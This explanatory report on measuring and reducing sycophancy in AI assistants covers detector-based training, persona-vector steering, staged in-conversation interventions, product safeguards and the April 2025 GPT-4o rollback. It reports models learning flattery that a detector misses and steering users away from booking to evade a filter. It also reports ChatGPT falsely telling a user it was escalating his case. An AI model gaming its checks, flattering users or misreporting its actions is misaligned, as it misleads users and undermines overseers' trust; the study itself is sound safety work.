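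| Kind of answer | Share before training | Corrected reward | Weight | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, flagged | 24% | 0 | 0.240 | 23% |
| Agrees, missed | 6% | 1 | 0.163 | 15% |
| Corrects, wrongly flagged | 7% | −1 | 0.026 | 2% |
| Corrects, not flagged | 63% | 0 | 0.630 | 60% |

Agreement rises from 30% to 38%, and the share of agreeing answers that the detector misses rises from 20% to 40%. Training has selected for agreement that the detector fails to flag. Something similar happened in the booking simulation, where a filter blocked false claims of success and the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

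The detector flagged 31% of answers before training and 25% afterwards, even though true agreement rose. A developer who judged the result with the same detector could therefore wrongly conclude that the penalty was working.

A larger penalty reduces agreement but makes the problem harder to measure. With a penalty of 2, agreement ends at 28%, but the detector misses 65% of it and flags only 11% of all answers. Repeated training is worse if each round uses the latest model as its base. After three rounds with a penalty of 1, agreement reaches 70%, and the detector misses 83% of it.

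Developers can limit this by keeping a second, quite different detector out of training and using it only to check the result. Between rounds, they can also have people label a fresh sample of answers and retrain the first detector on the agreement it missed. Neither step is needed if the errors are random, because training can't exploit noise unrelated to the answer.

False alarms matter too. In the example, wrongly flagged answers fall from 10% of corrections to 4%. If the detector tends to flag corrections that begin with sympathy, the penalty will make the model's corrections less sympathetic, and an accuracy test won't detect the change.

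### Persona vectors

A developer can also use a model's activations to help find the training data that makes the model sycophantic. Anthropic's persona vectors, published in 2025, are directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. To find the sycophancy direction, researchers record the activations while the model gives sycophantic answers and while it gives non-sycophantic ones. They average each set and subtract the non-sycophantic average from the sycophantic one.

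Yang and colleagues used a closely related method on 450 questions from users who stated an opinion. The two answers in each pair differed only in the chosen letter, so the subtraction removed most of what was unrelated to agreement. To check that the direction affected behaviour, they added it to SmolLM3's activations, which raised the model's average sycophancy score on 20 open-ended prompts from 23 to 49.5 out of 100. In OLMo 3, subtracting the direction lowered the score from 27 to 16, but adding it had little effect.

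A developer can screen training data by measuring how much more strongly each example answer points in the sycophancy direction than the model's own answer would. Examples with a large difference are likely to make the model more sycophantic. *Concept Influence* (2026) tested this method on datasets known to cause broad misbehaviour in models. On every dataset, the method was better at reducing sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B than influence functions, an older way to estimate how much each example affects a model.

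Screening works less well when the sycophancy doesn't come from a small set of bad examples. Blank and colleagues screened preference data with a related method that looks for examples matching the change in activations during preference training. Removing 60,000 examples didn't reduce sycophancy, although the method's developers had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% by removing 30,000. Many examples probably each contributed a little to the sycophancy, which would explain why swapping the labels worked and deleting suspicious examples didn't.

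A developer should also screen the example replies used before preference training. The three model families that Yang and colleagues studied were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many example replies as comparisons, and the four datasets that pointed most strongly in the sycophancy direction all consisted of example replies. But data that scored high on this direction tended to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while low-scoring data was drier, so removing the highest-scoring examples could remove friendliness along with sycophancy.

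A developer who wants to keep the data can instead use preventative steering, which means adding the sycophancy vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model towards sycophantic answers, the model's weights don't need to change as much in that direction. Once the vector is removed, the model should be less sycophantic than if it had trained on the same data without it.

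Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned the models on data chosen to produce either sycophancy or hallucination, which raised scores for the intended trait to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest steering, sycophancy ended at 28% in Llama 3.1 8B, 60% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76% in Qwen2.5-14B. The vector therefore blocked only part of the data's effect, though most developers would start with data that is much less sycophantic.

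MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points with stronger steering for either trait. But steering against sycophancy changed how the models responded to harmful requests. On one test, the success rate of attacks on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while on Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 20% to 14%. Qwen2.5-14B did no worse on that test but complied with 59% of the unsafe prompts in another, up from 42%. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these changes may be noise. Still, a stable accuracy score isn't evidence enough that steering is safe, so developers should repeat their other safety tests.

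### Keeping accuracy and warmth

A model can resist pressure simply by becoming stubborn. Mohsin and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving each question two sets of evidence that supported opposite conclusions. The user always pressed for the same conclusion, so the model had to resist the user when the evidence pointed the other way and could agree when it didn't. The reward had five parts:

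- staying close to the answer the model gave without pressure
- matching the evidence supplied
- taking the opposite side when the evidence contradicted the user
- avoiding hedges and endorsements of the user's opinion
- being correct, for questions in mathematics and physics

When the researchers removed the penalty for hedging and agreement, a score for those behaviours rose from 0 to 0.29, but the model's resistance to pressure hardly changed. When they instead removed the reward for staying close to the answer it gave without pressure, its answers shifted about five times as much under pressure.

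Training also reduced sycophancy under a kind of pressure that it hadn't included. On a test by Sharma and colleagues in which the user suggests a wrong answer, the sycophancy rate fell by 15 to 17 percentage points in all five models. That is one of the better results of 2026, but the rates after training were still between 53% and 64%. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the models rarely gave in even before training, and the rate fell by at most 4 points.

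The results on social sycophancy were less encouraging. On ELEPHANT, the models validated users less and gave more direct advice, improving by 11 to 18 points, but they didn't get better at challenging a doubtful premise or judging the user's conduct. Because ELEPHANT also counts sympathy in a sound reply as validation, part of this improvement, and of GPT-5's, may be a loss of warmth.

An assistant can be warm without being sycophantic. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 open models agreeable and disagreeable personas. The agreeable personas made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B considerably more sycophantic, but GPT-OSS 20B was much less susceptible. The study recommends telling an agreeable persona to be supportive but put accuracy first. It changed only the models' instructions, so it can't show what training would do. A developer could apply the same idea in training by rewarding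 replies that comfort the user while challenging a false premise, and penalizing replies that correct the user coldly or warmly agree with the premise.

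## Intervening in stages during a conversation

Retraining takes time, so a provider may also want to change what the assistant does while a conversation is going wrong. Many companies have no other option, because they build on another company's model and can't retrain it. Some failures develop only over many messages. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025).

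In most proposals, software estimates at each turn the risk that the assistant will mislead the user. Above one threshold, the software makes a mild change, such as telling the assistant to put evidence first, and above a higher threshold it makes a stronger one. Some systems then check the assistant's draft before the user sees it.

### The Silicon Mirror

Shah (2026), in *The Silicon Mirror*, describes a complete system of this kind, which an operator can wrap around an existing model. It uses text patterns to score the user from 0 to 1 on three traits:

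- A, how much the user expects agreement
- S, how critically the user weighs information
- C, how confident the user is in a mistaken belief

The software also looks for seven persuasion tactics, including pleading, aggression and appeals to authority. It then calculates

risk = (0.3A + 0.2(1 − S) + 0.3C) × tactic multiplier + length bonus,

with a maximum of 1. The length bonus is zero for the first three turns, then grows by 0.03 a turn up to 0.15. Each trait score is a running average in which the newest message counts for 40%, so one angry message has a limited effect.

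Suppose a user writing a speech says that the Berlin Wall fell in 1987. The first message gives A = 0.5, S = 0.5 and C = 0.6, with no persuasion tactic. From then on the user insists as strongly as the scale allows (1, 0 and 1) and cites a history teacher. This example assumes a multiplier of 1.2 for an appeal to authority. On the third turn the risk is

(0.3 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.86) × 1.2 = 0.80.

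| Turn | A | S | C | Length bonus | Risk | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.43 | Default |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.69 | Default |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.80 | Stricter |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.89 | Stricter |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.96 | Strictest |

Up to a risk of 0.7, the assistant follows a default prompt to give balanced help and correct errors gently. Above 0.7, a stricter prompt instructs it to value accuracy over agreeableness and to lead with specific facts. Above 0.9, the prompt requires it to identify the false claim, present the evidence against it, explain why agreeing would do harm, and offer alternatives. The system also withholds some reference material as the risk rises, starting with summaries of how facts relate. Shah reasons that an assistant can more easily slant these summaries than raw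 text to please the user.

Once the risk passes 0.7, a critic (a separate call to a language model) checks that each draft follows the prompt in force and does not validate a false premise. If the draft fails either check, the assistant rewrites it, up to twice. The second rewrite goes to the user without another check.

Shah tested the system on 437 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of common misconceptions. The user asserted each misconception over three turns with growing pressure. The table shows how often the final answer was sycophantic.

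| | No intervention | "Be truthful" prompt | Silicon Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.6% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% |

On Claude, the full system beat a plain instruction to be truthful by three answers out of 437, which could easily be chance. On Gemini, the plain instruction did better, by a margin that is unlikely to be chance. Shah says this is because the text patterns came from conversations with Claude. In the Gemini conversations, the risk score stayed near 0.36, so the stricter stages never activated.

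The fall from 46.0% to 14.2% on Gemini must then have come from the default prompt. That prompt may also explain much of the improvement on Claude, because the stricter stages activated in only 7 of the 100 TruthfulQA scenarios on which Shah checked the risk score. An operator should probably start with a plain prompt and add stages only if they work better than the prompt alone.

The test also leaves out the situations where stages should matter most. Its conversations have only three turns, so the length bonus never applies. Every user in the test was wrong, so the results don't show what happens when a user persists because the assistant is wrong. Matching text patterns doesn't verify a date, so a user who insisted just as firmly on 1989 would probably get a similar risk score. The judge also counted some warm openings before a correction as sycophantic, so part of the improvement may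 come from the assistant being less warm.

### Watching the user or the assistant

Like Shah's score, the one in *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) depends on what the user writes, but it has no thresholds. A classifier estimates how closely the user's latest message resembles posts from Reddit communities about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences. The researchers gave the assistant this score at every turn and let it adjust its reply.

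The test used 34-turn conversations with simulated users, language models imitating the Reddit posts of people who often described such experiences. Without the score, the users' delusion-related language increased over the conversation. With it, the trend reversed for GPT-5 (from a slope of +0.021 to −0.019) and for two small open models. The assistants also elaborated less on the user's premises and asked more neutral questions. But the score measures language, not belief, so a fall may partly reflect a change of subject. Real users may also respond differently.

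In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) monitor the assistant's replies instead. The provider can see the replies and has the most control over them, but whether a reply harms someone depends on circumstances the provider can't see. Their detector checks for eight behaviours, such as claiming to be conscious, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, or promising to support the user's beliefs whatever the evidence.

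A lightweight classifier screens every reply, and a judge model examines only the suspicious ones. On replies labelled by a person, 86% of the detector's flags were correct and it found 76% of the real cases, averaged over the eight behaviours it looks for. On the public WildChat conversations, the screening step avoided 97.1% of the calls to the judge, which makes it more practical to check every turn. In conversations drawn from real delusional spirals, flagged replies tended to come in clusters, so several flags close together may be a better trigger for intervening than a single flag. However, only one of the eight behaviours, the promise of unconditional support, directly concerns agreement, so an assistant that repeatedly confirmed false claims could go undetected.

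Judging each turn separately also can't capture how earlier messages change the meaning of a later one. For example, a request for a neighbour's work schedule looks ordinary unless the user has spent an hour describing the neighbour as a spy. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) has this limit because it scored each reply alongside only the message before it, although the average score closely tracked ratings of whole conversations.

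### Friction and belief versioning

Beaumaster and Schrater base their intervention on the user's beliefs. They test it in the spiral model from Chandra and colleagues, with a user who suspects a neighbour is a spy.

The software tracks the user's uncertainty, measured as entropy, which is highest when all possibilities seem equally likely and falls to zero at certainty. When uncertainty has been falling and belief in the claim rising over the last three turns, the software applies friction, which moves the belief 30% of the way back to 50:50. A user who is 90% sure ends up at

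0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%.

Belief versioning adds a record of the user's past beliefs, modelled on the software programmers use to return to earlier copies of their code. The system saves a copy of the user's belief whenever it is between 10% and 90%, fairly uncertain and not changing quickly. It then uses friction to test what the user wants. Beaumaster and Schrater assume that users are either growth-seekers, who accept the friction, or validation-seekers, whose belief regains 60% of what it lost. In the example, a validation-seeker's belief rises from 78% back to about 85%, and the software counts anything above 83% as resistance. Resisting the first two times is enough for the software to restore the last saved belief.

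Beaumaster and Schrater simulated 1,000 conversations of 50 turns for each method, with a bot that was sycophantic 90% of the time. A conversation counted as a spiral if the user's belief in the false claim passed 90%.

| Intervention | Spirals | Average final belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 54% |
| Friction | 16.6% | 40% |
| Belief versioning | 9.0% | 32% |
| Continuous friction | 0% | 50% |

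Continuous friction, which rises and falls with a predicted risk of spiralling, eliminated spirals by holding every user near 50:50, so nobody became certain of a falsehood but nobody learned anything either. Beaumaster and Schrater therefore propose that an intervention should fail if the average final belief is between 45% and 55%. The idea is sensible, but an average is a poor test because it would also be 50% if half the users were certain of the truth and half were certain of the falsehood. The untreated group averaged 54% and should fail by this rule, although the paper lists it as passing. A better test would be how many users reach the truth.

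The 9.0% figure may also be fragile. When the bot was sycophantic 91% of the time instead of 90%, the spiral rate with belief versioning was 21.3%, a surprisingly large jump. The simulated difference between validation-seekers and growth-seekers depends heavily on how strongly validation-seekers are assumed to resist. At the assumed 60%, validation-seekers spiralled 38.7% of the time and growth-seekers 0.8%. At 30%, the rates were 11.2% and 6.1%.

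Beaumaster and Schrater also kept the simulated user but replaced the bot with GPT-4o, instructed to be highly sycophantic. About four in ten replies neither clearly confirmed nor clearly disputed the claim. When the researchers counted these as confirmation, spirals fell from 100% to 47% with friction and 16.5% with belief versioning. When they coded them the other way, spirals fell from 55.8% to 0% with friction but only to 37% with belief versioning. Both methods reduced spirals under either coding, but which one worked better depended on how the unclear replies were coded. Without the sycophantic instructions, GPT-4o produced almost no spirals, so operators can prevent some spirals by not instructing the model to be sycophantic.

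### What restoring a belief could mean

In the simulation, a belief is a number that the software can read and overwrite. A real assistant has to infer a user's belief from what they write, and can change it only by persuading them. Even though the simulated users behaved as the system assumed, it identified their type with only 55.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It recognised 67.9% of validation-seekers but, if the two types were equally common, only about 43% of growth-seekers. Real people are harder to classify, because the same person may want a frank answer about a mortgage and reassurance about a marriage.

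An operator can restore a conversation to an earlier point. When Claude ends an abusive conversation, Anthropic lets the user edit an earlier message and continue from there. Doing something similar in a belief spiral would remove the assistant's recent agreement from its context and might make its next answer sounder, although the user would still remember everything the assistant had said.

The assistant could also remind the user of their earlier view. It might point out that on Monday they thought the neighbour was probably just working nights, then ask what they have learned since, apart from what the assistant told them. This would give the user a reason to reconsider without overriding their judgement. But it is only a suggestion, and a person who feels contradicted by their own words may defend their new view more firmly.

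The simulation models friction as a pull towards uncertainty, but for real users it means extra effort. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six kinds of friction on 24 people doing short writing tasks. One chatbot answered only with questions, and another made users draft their own answer before seeing its reply. All six designs took more time and effort than an ordinary chatbot and made people feel more ownership of their text. The designs worked best when the extra effort went into the task, and got in the way when it went into satisfying the interface. Chen and Gero had already dropped a design with long waits, partly because it risked feeling punitive.

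The study didn't measure beliefs, so it can't show that friction interrupts a spiral. It does suggest that asking users what evidence would change their minds is more promising than making them wait.

### What products do

ChatGPT already showed break reminders during long sessions when OpenAI published *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* in September 2025. In the post, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would also start sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI had found in tests that they follow safety guidelines more consistently.

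Later that month, users of GPT-4o noticed the switching and reacted strongly. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that switching happens message by message and is temporary, and that ChatGPT will say which model is active if the user asks.

In October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians, extended rerouting, and expanded access to crisis hotlines. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three measures of the effect. The first two columns compare the updated GPT-5 with the August version, and the last compares it with GPT-4o.

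| Subject | Fall in undesired replies in live use | Compliance on difficult tests | Fall in undesired replies, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

These are large improvements, and the clinicians' judgements make it less likely that they come only from OpenAI's automated graders. But the company retrained the model and changed the product at about the same time, so none of the figures isolates the effect of rerouting or break reminders. Nor do they measure what happened to users afterwards. OpenAI also built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which is partly why the August scores were low.

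It is also uncertain whether a reasoning model is the right model to switch to. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested models on conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals. It found no consistent improvement in models that were newer, larger or reasoned before answering. It didn't test ChatGPT's routing, but an operator should check that the second model handles conversations like these better than the first before switching users to it.

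The 2026 successors use context from before the latest message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In tests with GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In long single conversations, a wider set of updates improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. For now, the summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they wouldn't normally include a user's growing belief that they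 have made a historic discovery.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a staged procedure for involving another person. An adult user nominates a friend or relative, who has to accept. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish in under an hour, and decide whether to send an alert. The alert gives the general reason but includes no messages from the chat.

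Anthropic takes a milder step on Claude.ai, where a classifier looks for signs of suicide or self-harm and triggers a banner with links to human support.

Detection does little good unless someone acts on it. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, one of the two men Chandra and colleagues mention, and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to him. This suggests that the company could have noticed, though it doesn't show that anyone was running the tools at the time. When Brooks tried to report the problem, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review.

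Human review can also become a bottleneck. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it must review. Announced protections may also not work. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested the product and found that guardrails weren't working as promised.

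### Warnings as a first stage

A warning is the easiest mild intervention to add, but the evidence for it is discouraging. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side. Some people saw no label, while others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation, saying that the chatbot was AI, that it might validate them even when they were wrong, or that such validation had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

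The first banner had no detectable effect. The other two slightly reduced people's trust in the assistant and their wish to use it again. But people felt about as sure that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to make amends. The confidence intervals are consistent with a small benefit, though probably one too small to rely on. A company that measured only trust might wrongly conclude that its warning protected people.

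Some laws require reminders that a chatbot isn't human. In an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague argue that these reminders could worsen distress in people who are already isolated. The reminders also give no new information to people who knowingly turned to a chatbot for company.

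### Who decides that a user is spiralling?

Adults are entitled to hold beliefs that other people find absurd, and to become surer of them. People also become more certain as they learn. Someone who finds three good sources on the Berlin Wall quickly becomes certain that it fell in 1989, and software that detects only falling uncertainty would treat them like someone in a spiral. Beaumaster and Schrater accept that the friction they propose could suppress true beliefs. They also warn that an operator could apply this friction selectively to conclusions the operator dislikes.

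When a condition is rare, even an excellent detector's flags would mostly be wrong. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. In a million messages, it would flag 99 of the 100 real cases along with 9,999 others, so about 99% of its flags would be mistaken. Clinicians also don't always agree on the right response. In OpenAI's reviews, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time.

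Defenders of intervention can reply that an agreeable assistant already influences its users, so leaving it alone isn't neutral. This is persuasive when the intervention changes only what the assistant says, because nobody has a right to have a false claim confirmed and users can still reject a franker answer. It is less persuasive when the provider slows the conversation, replaces the model the user chose or contacts somebody else, because those steps take away options.

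Intervening in stages answers part of the objection about errors. If 99 flags in 100 are mistaken, the first response must not harm the people wrongly flagged, so it could be a more careful reply or an open question. Stronger steps need better evidence, such as repeated flags or a human review. A provider can also avoid some judgments about its users by monitoring the assistant's replies, as Akpinar and colleagues do. Estimating a user's mental state is more intrusive, and Shimgekar and colleagues warn that such scores may be sensitive health information and call for consent and clear explanation.

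It also matters whether users are told about a model switch. ChatGPT names the active model when asked, but a user who doesn't suspect a switch has no reason to ask. A visible notice would respect the user's choice more, though it might make someone in distress feel watched. If people find the measures overbearing, some may move to a less restrictive product, a risk that Akpinar and colleagues also raise. A provider should therefore track how many people leave after an intervention as well as how the remaining conversations go.

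Many users would welcome some friction if they could choose it. Noshin and colleagues found that some people give ChatGPT a different persona to make it less flattering, and Anthropic advises users to rephrase questions, start new conversations and talk to someone they trust. But the people who most need such measures may be the least likely to use them. Trusted Contact partly solves this by letting people name a contact in advance, while they are well. They can still remove the contact at any time, including during a crisis. Making removal slower would protect some users, but it would also hold people to a choice they no longer wanted.

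## Staged release and rollback: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

When a released model flatters nearly everyone, intervening in individual conversations is not enough, and the company has to withdraw that version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It published two accounts of what happened, and a New York Times investigation that November added details of the internal decision.

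### How the update passed review

OpenAI builds an update from many small changes to training. It tests each change separately, then combines them in one model and evaluates the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

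Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in the Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, later called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The return rate had by then become an important measure at the company.

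Before each launch, experienced staff also spend time talking to the new model, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said this one felt slightly off. By OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never became a formal test finding. But if the Times is right, OpenAI's staff had identified the problem before the launch.

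OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though the company's written rules for model behaviour discouraged it and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores against a few people's unease. It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, finds OpenAI's mistake understandable. He estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check, and says researchers tend to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. He also suggests that the new version may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, a good average score could have been accurate but still a poor basis for the release decision.

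### From release to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it published few details about what had changed. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), he also admitted that the model still "glazes too much", meaning it flatters people too much.

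Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI monitored feedback and early use for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable.

Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts. The old one included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The new prompt was a temporary workaround, and OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem.

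OpenAI began a full rollback on Monday 28 April. It took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday, Fortune reported that Altman had announced that all free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would hopefully get it later that day.

The restored version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described its answers as more balanced, but Altman had already said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI chose GG because going back further would have undone improvements in mathematics, science and coding. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, also says the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

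### Why the A/B test missed the problem

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. It then judged the A/B test by the same kind of ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. Because training and testing both measured users' approval, OpenAI could not tell from the test whether the model had won approval by being more useful or more agreeable.

Suppose approval equals quality plus half a point for every point of unwarranted agreement. Version A improves quality by 2 points and leaves agreement unchanged, so its approval rises by 2. Version B loses 1 point of quality but gains 8 points of agreement, so its approval rises by 3. Training on approval pushes the model towards version B, and an A/B test that measures approval also favours B.

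The release decision needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on user approval, such as how often the model corrects users who are wrong. A larger A/B test wouldn't remove the bias toward agreement, because adding users reduces random error but not a bias that most of them share. Testing more candidates could make the problem worse, since choosing the one with the highest approval selects for agreement again.

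Microsoft had a similar problem with its search engine, Bing. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug gave people very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. The researchers warn against basing release decisions on a measure that can improve when the product gets clearly worse. They recommend counting how often each user comes back, on the assumption that satisfied people return more. That measure can detect bad search results, which eventually drive people away, but it wouldn't have stopped HH. People also came back more often with HH, possibly because it flattered them.

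Han and colleagues suggest that Meta could use its classifier of heart reactions to decide which models to release, as well as to train them. They add that release decisions should use the classifier only alongside separate checks of qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy. Without those checks, Meta would have the same problem as OpenAI. The classifier's close match with live reactions wouldn't solve that problem, because it shows only that the classifier predicts hearts, not that answers with more hearts are better.

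It is less clear why the public reacted so badly to a version that the test users had liked. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, published while the rollback was finishing, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may have enjoyed the praise at first and tired of it within days. The people who complained may also have been unusual, and the average user may still have liked HH. OpenAI's accounts give no figures from the A/B tests, so outsiders can't tell.

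The cause of the sycophancy is also uncertain. In its second account, published on 2 May, OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that each of the combined changes, not only the thumbs reward, may have contributed. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Retraining the model without each change in turn would be a more direct test, but neither account reports such a test.

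Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams investigating HH blamed training that gave too much weight to conversations users had liked. According to To Vima, OpenAI also trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers. If the March update was one of these updates, that could help explain why GG was already sycophantic. Either way, OpenAI was both training on users' approval and using it to choose what to release.

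### What OpenAI promised to change

In its second account, OpenAI promised to:

- treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even without precise measurements and even when A/B results look good
- add an opt-in "alpha" phase before some releases
- include sycophancy evaluations in the release process
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
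- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise matters most, because OpenAI had used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress, not to block launches. OpenAI has since cancelled at least one release because of a model's behaviour, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), though the faults in that case were deception and acting without permission.

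*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critique of OpenAI's second account, argues that if the hands-on testers collectively object to a model, the company shouldn't launch it until someone has convinced them. This veto would probably have stopped HH, but it would also delay some good models that testers dislike only for being unfamiliar. The company should therefore follow each objection with a test designed to find the suspected fault.

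The critique also points out that OpenAI didn't promise to stop using thumbs data as a reward. Better release tests can catch a sycophantic model, but if the training reward stays the same, the next candidate may be sycophantic too.

### A ladder of release stages

Software companies often release a change to a few users before releasing it to everyone else. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines this practice, called canarying, as deploying a change partially and for a limited time, then evaluating it to decide whether to continue the rollout. The users who receive the change are the canary, and the rest are the control.

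The tables below apply this idea to sycophancy. The ladder is illustrative, with invented thresholds, and is not any company's published procedure. The flag rate is the share of sampled conversations that a judge model marks as sycophantic. Lean, measured in the pre-release tests, is positive when a model agrees too much.

| Release stage | Measurement | Trigger for stopping | Who decides | Time limit | Condition for resuming |
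|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Lean on 2,000 questions, against the current version; reports from ten hands-on testers | Lean rises by 5 points, or three testers describe the same fault | Head of model behaviour | Two weeks | A revised model passes, including a new test for any fault the testers found |
| Opt-in group of 20,000 | Flag rate, with half the group on the current version; written reports | Flag rate is a quarter higher, or 20 people describe the same fault | Head of model behaviour | One week | A revised model passes the internal test |
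| 1% of users | Flag rate by topic, accuracy and approval in an A/B test | Flag rate rises significantly on any listed topic, or approval rises while accuracy falls | Release manager on duty can stop it; only the head of safety can restart it | One week | The team finds the cause, and a revised model passes both earlier stages |
| Full release | Flag rate in 10,000 conversations a day, against 1% of users kept on the old version; complaints | Flag rate is 20% higher for two days running | Release manager on duty | 30 days of daily checks | Flag rate matches the old version's for a week |

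If no decision has been made when the time limit for one of the first three stages expires, the candidate should not advance. Otherwise, pressure to meet a launch date could lead to approval despite unresolved concerns.

The internal test needs 2,000 questions to reduce the standard error of a difference in lean to about 1.9 points, so that a 5-point rise is unlikely to occur by chance.

If the full release crosses its threshold, the company has three possible responses.

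| Response | Measurement | Trigger for using it | Who decides | Time limit | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt patch | Flag rate and lean with the new prompt | The full release crosses its threshold | Release manager on duty | 48 hours | Keep the model only if both measures match the old version's; otherwise roll back |
| Removal of the reward signal | Lean of a model retrained without it | Investigators find that the signal rewards agreement with false beliefs | Head of training | Before the next update | Restore the signal only at a weight that doesn't raise lean |
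| Rollback | Lean of the older version, measured in advance; flag rate after the change | The patch fails, or there is credible evidence of serious harm | Release manager on duty, without further approval | 24 hours to finish | A new candidate starts again at the internal test |

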